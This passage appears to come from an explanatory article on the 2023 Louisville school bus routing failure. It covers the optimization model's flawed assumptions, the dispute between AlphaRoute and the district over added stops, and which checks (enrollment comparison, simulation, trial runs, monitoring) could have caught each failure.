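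The passenger numbers were probably wrong in the opposite direction. The plan reserved seats for all of the roughly 62,700 eligible students, but drivers counted only about 51,100 riders in December 2023 (some families may have stopped using the buses because of the failure). The model therefore probably assumed fuller and faster buses than the real ones. In the terms used for the van, it was neither a relaxation nor a restriction, because it could reject workable plans and accept unworkable ones.

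The district received the final routes around July 17, although it normally finished its routes by July 1. The final routes left out most of two schools and had no stops for about 1,500 students who had kept their places at their old schools. Some students had to cross a large road without a crosswalk to reach their stop. Some afternoon buses were due later than the plan's own limit of 40 minutes after dismissal.

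On the first morning, 45% of the arrivals recorded by GPS at schools with a 7:40 start came after the bell. The figure was 74% at schools that started at 8:40 and 82% at those that started at 9:40, as one would expect if delays carried over from run to run. In the afternoon, 16% of the recorded arrivals came more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Some of these readings may be wrong, because the district hadn't properly set up the GPS zones around its schools.

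### Who broke the plan?

AlphaRoute blamed changes the district made after receiving the routes. It said staff had added about 5,000 stops without updating the travel times on some routes or adjusting the later trips of the same buses.

Prismatic Services answers that at least some of these stops were needed to repair the plan. It estimates how many were needed for each flaw, including 3,000 for the 1,500 students without stops. Its estimates total 5,018, almost exactly the increase from 33,363 stops to 38,389. But neither the company nor the district could say why each stop had been added, so the match doesn't prove that all of them were necessary.

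Both explanations can be right. The plan lacked stops that students needed, and once staff added them by hand, the calculated arrival times no longer applied. Even a solver's certificate would have covered only the original plan.

The two sides also disagree about the delay. According to Louisville Public Media (2024), AlphaRoute says it delivered a final plan in May and the district asked for an entirely new one with new data in June. The lead reviewer, Tatia Prieto, replied that the May files were incomplete and that AlphaRoute had shared them only so that staff could see where the stops were.

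The review also found failures unrelated to the calculation. District leaders kept the transportation department out of most of the planning. Several days before school started, they had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When one school said that some of its buses weren't due until more than an hour after dismissal, they essentially told it to wait and see what happened on the first day. WDRB reported that the superintendent later said the district agreed with all the review's transportation recommendations.

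### Which check fits which failure?

The review's findings suggest the following checks:

| Failure | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|
| Students and schools without stops | Compare the plan with the enrollment list |
| Buses due later than the plan allowed | Substitute the plan into the model's limits |
| Unsafe walks to the stop | Add a constraint on road crossings |
| Outdated travel times after new stops | Recalculate every affected run |
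| Delays that carry over to later runs | Simulate whole days |
| Boarding that takes longer than planned | Time a trial run with students |
| Directions that drivers can't follow | Have the drivers practice the routes |
| New delays during the day | Monitor the buses |

The first two need no optimization. Widening the model would cover the rule about crossings, but only if somebody thinks of the rule and has the data. The district's transportation staff could have helped, since they knew the roads and found many of the problems once they saw the routes.

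A simulation runs a fixed plan many times under varying conditions. Suppose a bus makes three runs with no spare time between them and is due at each school five minutes before the bell. Each run takes either as long as planned or four minutes longer, with equal probability. The bus always reaches the first school before the bell. It arrives after the bell at the second school 25% of the time, when both runs have been slow, and at the third 50% of the time. If the bus were due 15 minutes before each bell, it would always arrive before the bell, because the total delay is at most 12 minutes.

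A robust model with the same range of delays would require at least 12 minutes before the third bell, which would prevent every late arrival within that range. The simulation shows how often the original plan fails, which helps the planner decide whether the extra time is worth adding. Both methods depend on the assumed delays. If rain is equally likely to slow all the runs or none of them, the bus is late at the second school half the time too. And if an agent uses a boarding time of five seconds in both the plan and the simulation, the simulation will contain the same mistake as the plan.

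A trial run with real students can reveal such a mistake because it includes boarding. Driving the routes with empty buses tests only the directions and the turns. The directions also needed testing. Drivers who were used to about 12 pages received more than 30, with no directions from a school to the first stop of the next run, and they had no more practice time than usual.

In March 2022, the district's staff proposed a trial that would change the start times and routes of a small number of schools that August. The district dropped this step and changed everything at once in August 2023. The trial would have measured boarding and driving times before the whole district depended on them, although it might have missed problems that appear only when hundreds of buses share the roads. *Findings Regarding JCPS Transportation Efficiency and Effectiveness* (Prieto, 2024), a set of slides for Kentucky's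 legislature, lists the lack of time for testing and feedback and the lack of early warning systems.

Monitoring can't prevent the first late bus, but it can give dispatchers time to protect later runs if they have spare buses and drivers. A plan that minimizes the number of buses tends to leave no spares. In November 2022, district staff expected to start the school year with about 550 drivers, 17 fewer than the number of buses in AlphaRoute's plan.
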